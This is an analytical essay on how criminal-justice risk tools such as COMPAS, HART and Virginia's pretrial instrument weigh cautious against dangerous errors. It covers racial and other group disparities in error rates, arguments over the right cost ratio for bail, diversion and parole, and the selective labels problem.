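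Hearing about few needless detentions can distort even a judge's carefully chosen weighting. Suppose she believes that a new crime is three times as bad as a needless detention, which implies detaining people whose risk of a new crime is above 25 per cent. If she gives crimes after release their full weight but needless detentions only a tenth of theirs, she will act as though the ratio were 30 to 1. Her cut-off will fall to about 3 per cent, and she may believe she is still applying the original one.

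The outcomes a judge does hear about tend to reassure her that she held the right people, but detention can itself cause those outcomes. Nearly four in five of the people held in Harris County were convicted, some of them because detention pushed them to plead guilty. If detention also caused some later crimes, a judge who looks up one of those cases will find a new arrest and conclude that she was right to worry.

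Police statistics have had a similar problem. Spragg explains that the national code for cases resolved through diversion did not count as a "positive outcome", so a force that diverted people could look worse at solving crime than one that charged them. Devon and Cornwall Police kept its own tally to correct for this. Deferred prosecution was due to get separate codes from April 2026, which should at least make these lenient decisions easier to see.

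There is limited evidence of how much officials respond to publicised cases. Heaton and colleagues give political blowback as a reason the bail system persists, but did not measure it. The Horton case is a single example of a legislature reacting to a crime. A better test would compare how often judges released people in the weeks before and after a notorious case, including judges who had nothing to do with it. Harris County's history fits the theory, since its judges kept detaining most misdemeanour defendants for years and the county changed course only after a lawsuit.

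## Do the errors fall harder on some groups?

Officials can apply the same cut-off to everyone and still refuse harmless people in one group twice as often as in another. The best-known evidence concerns COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial tool that American courts use at bail hearings and sometimes at sentencing. Its developer, Northpointe (now Equivant), keeps the formula secret, so outsiders have had to test COMPAS by comparing its scores with what people did afterwards.

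### COMPAS in Broward County

COMPAS scores a defendant from 1 to 10, with 1 to 4 labeled low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Broward County, Florida, used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the technical companion to a 2016 investigation, matched scores from 2013 and 2014 with the county's criminal records. It treated a medium or high score as a forecast of reoffending, and a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

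| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People in the comparison | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Of those who did not reoffend, share with a medium or high score | 45% | 23% |
| Of those who reoffended, share with a low score | 28% | 48% |
| Of those with a medium or high score, share who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to have a medium or high score, and White reoffenders were much more likely than Black ones to have a low score. COMPAS also gave a medium or high violence score to 38 per cent of Black defendants who had no new violent arrest, compared with 18 per cent of White defendants who had none.

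Northpointe replied that the tool was fair because a medium or high score was about equally likely to be right for Black defendants (63 per cent) and White defendants (59 per cent), so a judge could read it the same way for both. If anything, the scores understated the recorded reoffending of Black defendants. Among defendants with low scores, 35 per cent of Black defendants reoffended, compared with 29 per cent of White defendants. ProPublica answered that the tool may look fair to judges, who are its customers, but looks very different to a defendant it wrongly marks as a future criminal.

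According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), ProPublica's reporters kept too many reoffenders in their dataset, which raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. The mistake hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. But it means a medium or high score was right less often than the table suggests, by a rough calculation about 52 per cent of the time overall instead of 61.

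### Why both sides' figures were right

Northpointe measured what share of the people given a risk label reoffended, while ProPublica measured what share of the people who did not reoffend had been given that label. If two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool cannot make them equal on both measures.

The proof comes from the earlier formula for mistaken refusals, in which b is the base rate, f the share of safe people refused and h the share of harmful people refused. With v for the share of refusals that prove right, it rearranges to

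f = [b / (1 − b)] × [(1 − v) / v] × h.

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses this equation to explain the Broward figures. Suppose that in both groups, 60 per cent of the people a tool flags reoffend, and the tool flags 60 per cent of those who reoffend. It will then flag 42 per cent of the people who do not reoffend in a group with a base rate of 51 per cent, and 26 per cent in a group with a base rate of 39 per cent. This 16-point gap is about three quarters of the one ProPublica found, although the tool performs equally well in both groups by two reasonable tests.

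If the tool flagged 30 per cent of non-reoffenders in each group, and 60 per cent of the people it flagged in each group still went on to reoffend, it would have to catch 43 per cent of Black reoffenders and 70 per cent of White ones, which few people would call fair either.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores without a cut-off. Its three conditions are that a given score should mean the same risk in each group, that the average score of people who will reoffend should be equal across groups, and that the average score of people who won't should be too. A tool can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups reoffend at the same rate. Even meeting them approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal rates.

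The proof also applies to human judgement. A bail judge who has never seen a risk score but estimates risk accurately and treats equal risks equally will also detain harmless people more often in the group with the higher base rate. So ProPublica's figures alone can't show that COMPAS is worse than the judges who use it. But the proofs don't establish that a 21-point gap is acceptable, or that the recorded base rates match what people did.

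### How the cut-off moves the gap

The cost ratio sets the cut-off, which changes the size of the gap between groups. Suppose a tool is accurate for two groups of 100 people each, and Group A has more people in the higher risk bands.

| Risk | Group A | Harmless people in A | Group B | Harmless people in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 27 | 60 | 54 |
| 30% | 40 | 28 | 30 | 21 |
| 60% | 30 | 12 | 10 | 4 |
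| Total | 100 | 67 | 100 | 79 |

Officials refuse everyone above the cut-off, which is the same for both groups.

| Cost ratio | Cut-off | Harmless people refused in A | Harmless people refused in B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 12 of 67 (18%) | 4 of 79 (5%) | 13 points |
| 4 | 20% | 40 of 67 (60%) | 25 of 79 (32%) | 28 points |
| 10 | 9% | all 67 | all 79 | none |

Designers who raise the ratio from 1 to 4 may be thinking only of victims, but they also double the difference between the two groups' rates of refusing harmless people. That difference disappears only when the tool refuses everybody. Dividing one rate by the other makes the same change look like an improvement, because a harmless person in group A is 3.5 times as likely to be refused as one in group B at a ratio of 1, but only 1.9 times as likely at a ratio of 4.

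When ProPublica counted only high scores as a forecast of reoffending in its Broward County data, the false positive rates were 16 per cent for Black defendants and 5 per cent for White defendants. When it counted medium scores as well, the gap roughly doubled in percentage points, but the ratio between the rates fell from about three to about two.

Some of ProPublica's critics thought its cut-off was too low and preferred to flag only scores above 7. Chouldechova still found a considerable imbalance at that cut-off. She also pointed out that such a high cut-off is hard to reconcile with estimates that a missed reoffender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as a false alarm. Keeping the gap between groups small and missing few reoffenders will therefore often require different cut-offs, and a county may well want to do both.

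### Judges and a tool in one Virginia county

Much of this research reuses ProPublica's data, because courts rarely release their own. For *An assessment of racial disparities in pretrial decision-making using misclassification models*, Hochstedler Webb, Riley and Wells (2023) obtained new records from Prince William County, Virginia, covering 1,990 defendants from 2016 to 2019, about half Black and half White. The county used the Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument, which scores people on facts such as the current charge, criminal history, employment and drug use.

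The tool recommended detention for 19 per cent of Black defendants and 7 per cent of White defendants. Judges, who had the recommendations, detained 59 per cent of Black defendants and 45 per cent of White defendants. The tool was therefore 2.7 times as likely to recommend detention for a Black defendant as for a White one, while judges were 1.3 times as likely to order it. But judges detained four times as many people as the tool recommended. If they had followed the tool, they would have held 189 Black defendants instead of 587, and 70 White defendants instead of 451. Far fewer people would have been held, but a larger share of them would have been Black.

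The records don't show which defendants later missed court or reoffended before trial, so Hochstedler Webb and colleagues treated that outcome as hidden, and the tool's recommendation and the judge's decision as two imperfect measures of it. Their model estimates each defendant's risk from earlier missed court dates, unemployment, drug history and violent arrests, then estimates how often the tool and the judges were wrong for each race.

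| Estimated share | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Would fail, and the tool recommended detention | 86% | 49% |
| Would fail, and the judge detained them | 89% | 77% |
| Would not fail, and the judge detained them | 51% | 40% |

The tool recommended detention for fewer than one in 100 of the people who would not have failed, so on these estimates its racial gap is almost entirely in whom it wrongly recommended for release. It recommended release for half of the White defendants who would fail but only a seventh of the Black ones. The wrongful detentions came from the judges. Even among people who would not have failed and whom the tool had recommended for release, judges released 60 per cent of the White defendants and 49 per cent of the Black ones.

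The raw detention rates are reliable, but the division into right and wrong decisions is much less certain. The model lets race affect the mistakes of the tool and the judges, but not a defendant's underlying risk. Any racial difference that the four factors don't explain therefore counts as a mistake, even if it came from something the model left out, such as the seriousness of the charge. The four factors also overlap heavily with the tool's inputs, which probably explains why the tool is almost never wrong about harmless people.

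Stevenson's study of more than a million criminal cases in Kentucky, described in *UK police are using AI to inform custodial decisions*, found that risk scores produced neither the rise in racial disparities that critics had predicted nor the promised efficiency gains. Kent, Fazel and colleagues (2026), in *Risk assessment tools in policing contexts*, cite a review of 31 direct comparisons in which tools generally forecast better than unaided people. They conclude that an imperfect tool is often better than none. That is reasonable as far as accuracy goes, but a more accurate forecast can still have a wider gap between groups.

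### Women, young adults and poor areas

The complaint against COMPAS is simpler for women, because it overestimates their risk by Northpointe's own standard. In ProPublica's data, 47.5 per cent of women with a high score reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2 per cent of men with one. A court that weighted both errors equally would hold people only if their risk was above 50 per cent, so it should have released those women and held those men. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County didn't use it.

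Two later audits of COMPAS examined narrower groups. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) found that its predictions of reoffending were correct less often than average for women under 25 and for White people over 45. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) found shortfalls for many groups of women, the largest among White women. Both audits probably rely on the same Broward records, so they add detail but little independent confirmation.

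No theorem rules out correcting this. The same score corresponds to a different risk for women than for men, so a separate version for women could make a label equally reliable for both sexes. Men who would not reoffend would still be wrongly labelled high risk more often than women who would not, because men reoffend more often.

ProPublica found that people under 25 were 2.5 times as likely as middle-aged defendants to get a medium or high risk score, even after it allowed for sex, race, earlier crimes and whether they went on to reoffend. For violent crime, they were 6.4 times as likely. Yet *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* found that a forecast of reoffending was right more often for Black men under 25 than for White defendants in general, so the label did not exaggerate their risk. A young man who won't reoffend can still get a high score because many others his age do,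 and he can't change his age.

Poverty is harder to study, because tools rarely record income. It can still affect scores through other questions, such as Virginia's question about employment, where 35 per cent of the Black defendants and 29 per cent of the White ones were unemployed. HART's postcode and Mosaic predictors reflected poverty more directly. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025), a study of how soon people reoffend, suggests that housing, work and social support may help explain racial differences that risk scores don't explain. If so, helping some low-risk defendants find housing or work may do more good than improving the formula.

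### What anyone can say about Durham

HART did not use race as a predictor. Oswald and colleagues' summary of the 2013 test gives HART's accuracy overall and for serious offenders, but not by ethnic group. About 97 per cent of County Durham's residents were white at the 2021 census, so the force would have learned less from a breakdown by ethnic group than it might expect.

Suppose that 3 per cent of the 14,882 arrests in 2013 involved people from ethnic minorities. That is about 450 arrests, and a serious offence would have followed about 53 of them. An estimate of the share of serious offenders HART missed would then have a margin of error of about 13 points either way, and dividing the 53 among several minorities would make it useless. Cautious errors are easier to measure, because the other 390 or so arrests would give a margin of about three and a half points around HART's overall rate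 of 14 per cent. A gap as large as the one in Broward County would have been easy to see.

The force had enough arrests to compare men with women, and richer postcodes with poorer ones, much more precisely. Those comparisons would have been the most useful in Durham, where the complaints were mostly about class and neighbourhood.

The lack of evidence matters more for OASys, the main assessment in English and Welsh prisons and probation, because it covers a far more diverse population. Statewatch's *Over 1,300 people profiled daily by Ministry of Justice AI system* reports that the system held more than seven million risk scores. Computer Weekly quotes Sobanan Narenthiran, a former prisoner who now runs a social enterprise, as saying that structural racism may be coded into the scores, though this is a concern rather than a measured result. Kent and colleagues found no independent evaluation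 of OASys, and say that its developers co-wrote much of the published research on it.

### Could anyone close the gap?

One proposal is to give each group its own cut-off. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through an example in which a shared cut-off of 50 per cent flags 26.7 per cent of the safe people in the higher-rate group and 9.3 per cent of those in the lower-rate group. Lowering the lower-rate group's cut-off to 30 per cent raises its figure to 26.9 per cent. This makes the rates nearly equal by flagging almost three times as many safe people in the lower-rate group, and it helps nobody in the higher-rate group. Raising the higher-rate group's cut-off instead would spare more of its safe members, but the tool would also fail to flag more of its dangerous ones.

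Either way, two people with the same 40 per cent risk get different treatment because of their group. That is the main objection to the idea, and *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) accepts that equalising results between groups may unavoidably damage fairness between individuals. One cut-off treats the two kinds of error as equally serious, while the other treats one kind as 2.3 times as serious as the other, and it is hard to explain to a victim or defendant why that ratio should depend on race. American courts would very likely strike down such a rule.

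Removing suspicious inputs is more popular, but does less than people hope. Allan Brimicombe, a crime-data expert, estimated that 65 to 70 per cent of the items COMPAS uses would correlate strongly with race in America, according to UKAuthority's *HART system to assess risk of new offending*. Deleting race or postcode leaves the other correlated inputs in place. Chouldechova's equation applies whatever inputs a tool uses, so the trade-off remains as long as the base rates differ. Deleting an input can also do harm. For example, a tool that ignores sex will tend to overestimate women's risk. Removing an input makes most sense when the objection is to using that fact at all, as with Mosaic's guesses about a household's ethnicity.

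Others object to the base rates themselves. If two groups offend equally but the police arrest one more readily, arrest records will make that group appear to reoffend more. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, argued that equalising error rates would in theory reduce public safety somewhat. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, reply that researchers measured this loss using arrest records, which are skewed. Using methods meant to separate cause from correlation, they also conclude that models such as COMPAS increase the racial bias already in their data.

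They are right that predicting arrests less accurately need not make the public less safe, but their argument doesn't show that safety is unaffected. As they say, no reliable figures exist on who commits crimes, only on who gets arrested, so nobody can tell how much of the 12-point difference in Broward's base rates reflects a difference in offending.

Kent and colleagues suggest that a tool that forecasts violent crime may suffer less from this problem than one that forecasts any arrest. In Broward County, however, the gap in false positives was nearly as wide for violence as for offending in general.

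The harm done by unequal error rates also depends on what the label leads to. Chouldechova showed that, among people who do not reoffend, the average difference in treatment between two groups is the gap in their error rates multiplied by the difference between harsh and lenient treatment. If a medium or high score in Broward County meant 30 extra days in jail, Black defendants who do not reoffend would spend, on average, over six days longer in jail than White defendants who do not reoffend. If it meant a weekly phone call for a month, the average difference would be about one call.

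## What weighting could be justified?

The harm a wrong label does depends on what happens to the person who gets it, so one cost ratio is unlikely to suit bail, diversion and parole alike. People who defend a particular weighting usually argue from a legal maxim, a sum of costs or the duty to protect victims. These arguments lead to risk cut-offs ranging from under 10 per cent to over 90 per cent.

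### Ten guilty people and one innocent

The maxim "better that ten guilty persons escape, than that one innocent suffer" comes from William Blackstone, an eighteenth-century English jurist. Alexander Volokh's *n Guilty Men* (1997) collects other numbers, including four, from the basketball coach George Raveling. According to *Benefits of Error in Criminal Justice*, the exact ratio is unimportant, and people recite the maxim to express a general preference for false acquittals over false convictions.

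A cut-off needs a figure, though, and the maxim's ten, taken literally, makes convicting an innocent person ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one. If the same ratio applies to prediction, a cautious error is ten times as bad as a dangerous one, so k is one tenth and the threshold formula gives a cut-off of 1/1.1, or 91 per cent. A parole board that followed the maxim would refuse only prisoners who were more than 91 per cent likely to do serious harm. Philadelphia's probation department chose the reverse ratio, treating a dangerous error as ten times as bad as a cautious one, which implies a cut-off of 9 per cent.

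Hardly any forecast of serious crime comes near 91 per cent. Only a third of HART's high forecasts were right. Among the nine cases Urwin examined in detail, the most confident high forecast got 414 of the 509 votes, or 81 per cent, and HART's weighting probably inflated that share. In practice, the maxim would let nearly everyone into diversion.

Nobody is yet guilty of a predicted act. A man who will rob a shop in March is as innocent of that robbery in January as his neighbour who won't. One could conclude that anyone refused diversion, bail or early release because of a forecast is an innocent person made to suffer, and that no forecast can justify this. Stevenson and Mayson, in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, accept that many thoughtful people hold this view. But they point out that governments already hold people to prevent future harm, for example in quarantine, and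 that US courts have long allowed it.

The maxim is also about trials, where the only certain loss from acquitting a guilty person is that a deserved punishment is not imposed, though the person may offend again. A dangerous error by a risk tool always involves a new offence and usually a new victim. Ten to one in favour of the suspect therefore looks too lopsided for forecasts of violence, even to someone who accepts it for trials.

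The usual reasons for the maxim don't help much with choosing a better number. *The Consequences of Error in Criminal Justice* (2015) traces its prominence largely to a time when death was the only penalty for many crimes, and finds that this history offers no compelling justification for it today. Reiman and Van Den Haag, in *On the Common Saying that it is Better that Ten Guilty Persons*, looked for a systematic defence of it and found none. An essay on the website Quantitative Jurisprudence gives a better reason, that in a free society it is far worse for the government to deliberately take someone's liberty than for a private individual to harm another and escape punishment. That applies to forecasts too, since a court that detains someone does so deliberately. It supports making the state prove its case for detention, but gives little guidance on how strong the case must be, and it is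 a weaker argument when the state is only declining to offer a course instead of a prosecution.

### A day in jail or a burglary?

Stevenson and Mayson tried to find a weighting by measuring the harm detention causes and the harm it prevents. In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the Supreme Court allowed detention before trial when the government's interest in safety outweighs the defendant's interest in liberty. Stevenson and Mayson read this as a cost-benefit test, in which detention must prevent more harm than it causes. They add that a court cannot discount the defendant's suffering, because the law forbids punishment before conviction.

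Existing estimates of the cost of crime are mostly in money, and a rich person will pay more than a poor one to avoid the same burglary. So Stevenson and Mayson asked people to compare jail with crime directly. Respondents first listed what would be hard about each experience. They then chose between, say, a month in jail and a burglary, and anyone who chose jail was offered a longer stay, such as a year. Finally, they said how much time in jail would be as bad as the crime. They did this for burglary, robbery and serious assault, always imagining themselves as the person jailed or the victim. Stevenson explained in a podcast episode, University of Virginia School of Law's *Common Law S4 Ep 7*, that if the questions had been about George going to jail and Maria being burgled, people would have assumed that George had done something bad and cared less about him.

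The median respondent thought a day in jail was as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery, and a month as bad as a serious assault. *Virtually No One is Dangerous Enough to Justify Jail*, Mayson and Stevenson's article for general readers in The Appeal, reports that nearly a third of the sample had been in jail or prison or had a loved one who had. Another third had been victims of crime or had a loved one who had. The medians in both groups were almost the same as in the whole sample.

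If a serious assault is as bad as V months in jail, detaining someone for a month is worthwhile only when it is expected to prevent more than 1/V assaults. For the median respondent V is 1, so the court would have to be certain of preventing an assault. But respondents disagreed widely. *Visualizing Relative Harm and Detention* (Carter, 2021) reproduces the percentiles from the survey, and the last column gives the cut-off, 1/V, for each answer.

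| Place in the ranking of answers | Jail time as bad as a serious assault | Chance of an assault that would justify a month's detention |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 1 day | None is high enough |
| 25th percentile | 5 days | None is high enough |
| Median | 1 month | 100% |
| 75th percentile | 6 months | 17% |
| 90th percentile | 3.5 years | 2.4% |

Shortening the detention doesn't make it easier to justify. If the risk of an assault is about the same every week, halving the time in jail halves both the harm to the detainee and the number of assaults prevented. By the median answer, detention is justified only for someone expected to commit about one serious assault a month. Stevenson and Mayson give the example of a person with a 50 per cent chance of committing a serious assault in the next two weeks, whom a court might detain for that time.

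No tool can find such people. In a validation study of COMPAS that Stevenson and Mayson cite, 2.5 per cent of the highest-risk group were arrested again for a violent offence within a month, so a court would have to jail 40 of them for a month to prevent one such offence. Even if the police made an arrest for only one violent offence in four, the true rate would be 10 per cent, a tenth of the rate needed to justify detention under the median answer. Only the respondents most afraid of assault, roughly the top tenth, gave answers that would justify detaining this group.

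The threshold formula used so far counts detention as a harm only when the person would have been harmless. Stevenson and Mayson count it as a harm to everyone detained, because a person who will commit an assault next week still doesn't deserve jail for it today. This changes the cut-off from 1/(1 + k) to 1/k. When k is 10, the cut-off rises only from 9 to 10 per cent, but when k is 2, it rises from 33 to 50 per cent, so the choice matters most when the two harms are close in size.

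The survey did not ask about murder or rape, the crimes people fear most from a released defendant. Someone who would rather spend 30 years in jail than be killed should accept a month's detention to prevent a 0.3 per cent chance of a killing. The results are therefore a much stronger argument against detaining people to prevent burglary or robbery than against detaining them to prevent murder, although a 0.3 per cent chance of a killing within a month is very unusual.

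In Inquest's *Choosing Freedom*, Stevenson and Mayson concede that the method leaves out harm to families and neighbourhoods, and that people may not imagine jail or crime accurately. Their co-authors on that article, Bambauer and Roth (2021), had independently devised a similar survey about prison sentences and found that women were more willing than men to suffer a physical attack to avoid prison. Stevenson and Mayson found no significant difference between the sexes. Respondents also compared harms to themselves, whereas in a real decision the jail and the crime fall on different people.

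Courts evidently don't weigh the harms this way. A judge who accepted the median answer could justify jailing the whole highest-risk COMPAS group for a month only by counting the defendants' suffering at a fortieth of a victim's. Stevenson and Mayson suspect that something like this discount is at work. They say the version hardest to dismiss is the feeling that the defendant is to blame for the risk. That feeling conflicts with the presumption of innocence, but ignoring it can seem unjust when, for example, there is credible evidence that the defendant has threatened a particular person. They leave the conflict unresolved.

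### Durham's case for protecting victims

Durham's designers justified their weighting by the harm to victims. Urwin wrote that when someone with a low forecast goes on to commit a serious offence, a member of the community becomes a victim. But a wrong high forecast might mean that a suspect gets intensive police attention and the force wastes resources. Anyone would prefer the second outcome. Urwin accepted that some people have ethical doubts about deliberately overestimating risk, while others think protecting the public from serious harm is the ethical course.

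The second view has a lot in its favour, because victims have no say in who gets leniency, some injuries can't be undone, and preventing crime is a large part of the police's job. But Urwin's comparison leaves out that a high-risk forecast could deny a suspect in Durham the chance to avoid prosecution and a conviction. Her argument also assumes that refusing leniency protects somebody.

In HART's 2013 test, 2,752 people had high forecasts, and 931 serious offences followed. If all of these people had met the other conditions for Checkpoint, and prosecuting them had prevented one in ten of those offences, the force would have prevented 93 serious offences and needlessly refused Checkpoint to 1,821 people, about 20 for each offence prevented. Plenty of people would accept that trade to prevent a rape, but they might hesitate if the offence were a threat to kill, which HART also classed as serious.

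Lawrence Sherman, the Cambridge criminologist who worked with Barnes, argued the other side in the University of Cambridge feature. He said that for every suspect on bail who kills someone, tens of thousands of non-violent suspects are locked up longer than necessary. He gave no source for the figure. But if 20,000 people each spent one needless day in a cell, together they would spend about 55 years in custody for each killing, and holding them would not have prevented it. In a discussion of HART on the blog Practical Ethics, Oxford ethicists wrote that the choice between the errors depends on how much weight we give to different moral values, including the rights of the people whose freedom we restrict. That is true, but a police force that uses such a tool still has to choose a specific weighting for the errors.

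### Does anyone lose by not getting a favour?

Some people would say that a wrong refusal does no harm, because nobody has a right to a place on Checkpoint or, in many systems, to parole. A suspect who is refused is prosecuted in the ordinary way for an offence there is evidence they committed, so on this view they have lost a benefit but have not been wronged.

A police force offers diversion because it thinks people are better off with it, so it must also think that a cautious error, which wrongly denies someone a place, leaves that person worse off. If such errors did no harm, the cost ratio would be infinite, and the force should refuse everyone with any risk at all.

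Even without a right to diversion, a refused person can complain that the force offers it to others arrested for the same thing, but refused them diversion because of a serious crime they were not going to commit. That complaint would have been true for two thirds of HART's high forecasts.

A defender of the tool could answer that people accept forecasts about groups elsewhere, such as in car insurance, where young drivers pay more although most of them won't crash. But an insurer charges each driver roughly in proportion to the risk, whereas a cut-off is all or nothing, and a higher premium doesn't leave the driver with a criminal record.

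The objection is even stronger for detention. Upturn's *Comments to California Judicial Council on S.B. 10 and Pretrial Risk Information* argues that a tool can establish at most that a defendant resembles a riskier group. The court needs to know whether detention is the only reasonable way to get this defendant to court or keep the public safe, and a risk score does not show this. Judges also generalise from past defendants, but a hearing lets the defendant correct the record or suggest an alternative.

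The "favour" argument is partly right. Losing a chance of diversion is usually less serious than losing one's freedom before trial, so it is reasonable to give the lost chance less weight, but not zero weight.

### Same offence, different treatment

A more radical objection is that forecasts should play no part, because people who commit equal offences deserve equal treatment. According to Stevenson and Mayson, the central constraint on punishment is that the state may impose it only for a past wrongful act. Someone prosecuted for shoplifting because a model predicts they will commit a robbery is arguably being punished for the robbery too.

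Age can make a forecast differ widely from what an offender deserves. Urwin reports that people with high forecasts had committed their first recorded offence at about 17 and a half on average, compared with 32 for people with low forecasts. Starting young raised a person's HART forecast, but most people think a child who offends is less to blame than an adult. HART also counted postcode and intelligence reports, neither of which makes anyone more blameworthy. But many people believe that someone with an earlier conviction deserves a harsher response.

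Taken strictly, the objection rules out too much, including the lottery that Durham used for its trial and any attempt by a force to give its limited places to the people who would benefit most. A common reply is that desert only sets an upper limit on punishment. As long as ordinary prosecution isn't harsher than the offence deserves, the state can show some people mercy without wronging the rest.

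That reply fails if the ordinary punishment is already excessive. Bambauer and Roth compared sentences with the time in prison that people considered as bad as being a victim of the crime. They report that some crimes routinely lead to sentences grossly out of proportion to the harm. Where this happens, a person refused leniency because of a forecast gets more punishment than they deserve, and a tool that errs on the side of caution adds to the excess.

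English police already have an aid that looks mainly at the offence. Urwin describes a "gravity matrix", linked to magistrates' sentencing guidelines, that scores the seriousness of the current offence and allows for aggravating and mitigating factors. It does not forecast future danger, which Urwin saw as a weakness but which is its main merit for someone who holds the desert view. A sensible compromise for diversion would be to let the offence decide who is eligible and use the forecast only to choose how much support each person gets. A wrong forecast would then give someone too much or too little help, but nobody would be prosecuted because of it.

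### Bail, diversion and parole

The case for a high cut-off is strongest before trial. The law presumes defendants innocent even of the current charge, and the survey suggests that jail is very harmful. A court should also compare detention with the next strictest option, such as release with a tag or regular check-ins. If a tag would prevent half of the expected assaults, detention should be credited only with preventing the other half, so the risk needed to justify it doubles. Even a well-chosen cut-off can be too strict if the scores overestimate risk. Koepke and Robinson argue in *Danger Ahead* that this happens with tools trained on data from older bail systems, because the data don't reflect the benefits of recent reforms.

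Diversion is different because refusing it often prevents very little. Results from schemes like Checkpoint suggest that refusal may even increase reoffending. A police force could reasonably exclude people for serious offences, or where there is evidence of a threat to a particular victim, but excluding a shoplifter because of a forecast is harder to defend.

Parole falls between the two. A court has convicted the prisoner, so the ban on punishment before trial no longer applies, and some of the suffering of prison is deserved. If that suffering counted in full, refusing release for a year would have to prevent about 12 serious assaults to be justified, by the survey's median answer. If none of it counted, any risk would justify refusal. How much it counts should depend on why the prisoner is still in prison. Under an indeterminate sentence in England and Wales, the minimum term is the punishment,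 and imprisonment after it is meant to protect the public. After the minimum term, the prisoner is much more like a defendant awaiting trial, and there is little reason to discount the harm of holding them. A prisoner who asks for release halfway through an ordinary sentence has a weaker claim, provided the sentence was proportionate.

In all three settings, the forecast should cover the same period as the refusal. A two-year forecast is of little use to a court deciding whether to hold someone for three weeks.

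### Who should choose?

In The Appeal, Stevenson and Mayson call for legislatures to specify in law the probability, the kind of harm and the period that would justify detention. Legislators can be voted out, they debate in public, and their rule would apply equally in every courtroom. The Government Office for Science's *Emerging technologies for offender rehabilitation* (2026), the notes of an expert roundtable, likewise advises deciding what outcomes the justice system should aim for before considering technology. The main worry is that legislators react to notorious cases or, as in Louisiana, adopt a cut-off that was meant for something else.

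Agencies know more about their own tools and can adjust a cut-off when the evidence changes. But they are rarely blamed for a needless refusal, so they have a reason to be too cautious. Their choices can also be hard to see. Koepke and Robinson write that the frameworks for turning scores into decisions embody crucial moral judgements yet escape public scrutiny. In *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Harkens has a similar worry that the policy choices of UK public authorities can change people's legal protections without adequate oversight.

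Courts can assess defendants individually. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Pretrial Risk Assessments* calls for detention only where the prosecution has shown a substantial, identifiable danger by "clear and convincing evidence", with a right to a quick appeal. These are valuable safeguards against mistakes of fact, but they don't settle how to weight errors, because a judge can have excellent evidence that a defendant's risk is 10 per cent and still not know whether that is enough to justify detention. Judges also face the same lopsided pressure as agencies. Stevenson objects to calling their response caution, and says they err "on the side of one type of harm".

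A public panel would not have that problem, since its members would not be blamed for a particular release. The survey suggests that ordinary people can compare the harms when the question is clear. The Government Office for Science's experts considered it mostly a misconception that the British public is punitive, and said that people's views become more nuanced when they know the context. *Evaluating the Costs and Benefits of Pretrial Detention and Release*, a study of Bernalillo County, New Mexico, cites surveys that suggest mixed support for pretrial detention. But nobody elects a panel, and the wording of a question can sway its members, as Stevenson expected it would with George and Maria. The survey's answers for assault also ranged from a day to three and a half years, so any single figure would hide a lot of disagreement.

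The legislature has the best claim to set the weighting for detention, because taking liberty from people who haven't been convicted needs the clearest authority. It could ask a panel for a range of acceptable risks, then vote on a figure and leave courts to apply it case by case. Diversion schemes are smaller and change more often, so a police force could reasonably set its own ratio, as long as it published the figure and its reasons. Oswald and colleagues would keep algorithms out of some decisions, because those decisions affect society and people's welfare too much for an emerging technology to influence them. Legislators should also decide which ones, since a force that has just bought a tool is poorly placed to rule it out.

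## Why can only some of the errors be seen?

Whoever sets the weighting will later want to know how many errors of each kind the tool made. Part of that count is always missing, because no one can see when a refusal was needless.

Researchers call this the selective labels problem. The "label" is the outcome a tool learns to predict, and earlier decisions determine whose outcomes are known. For example, a judge might hear 1,000 bail cases in a year.

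| | Released | Held in jail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Came back to court, or would have | 630 | ? | ? |
| Missed court, or would have | 70 | ? | ? |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

The 70 released people who missed court are the dangerous errors, and the court knows who they are. The cautious errors are among the 300 people the judge refused, and there could be anywhere from 0 to 300 of them. Of the four error rates set out at the start, she can calculate only the share of released people who missed court, which is 10 per cent. She could have refused anywhere from 0 to 32 per cent of the safe people, and released anywhere from 19 to 100 per cent of the people who would miss court if released.

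Real datasets don't label unknown outcomes as unknown. People in jail nearly always attend court because guards bring them. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) points out that this attendance results from the detention, not from the defendant's own reliability. A developer who records it as a success trains the tool to rate the people judges worry about most as the safest. Leaving those cases out assumes that detained people would have behaved like released people with similar records, and counting them all as dangerous assumes that the judge was never too cautious.

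*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes filling in missing outcomes only where decision makers consistently agree. This helps if they agree because they are right, but judges can all make the same mistake. Every way of filling in missing outcomes depends on assumptions that nobody can verify.

### How a tool confirms its own refusals

Suppose a court releases anyone whose estimated risk of missing court is below 33 per cent, and rebuilds its risk tool each year from the newest outcomes. The first version misestimates the risk for two groups.

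| | True risk | First estimate | Decision | Estimate a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 20% | 40% | Hold everyone | 40% |
| Group B | 40% | 20% | Release everyone | 40% |

The court soon notices its mistake about group B, because 40 per cent of them miss court. It learns nothing about group A, so that estimate stays the same. After one rebuild, the tool classes both groups as too risky to release, although group A is safe enough. Because only estimates that are too low tend to be corrected, a tool can become stricter over time without anyone changing the cost ratio.

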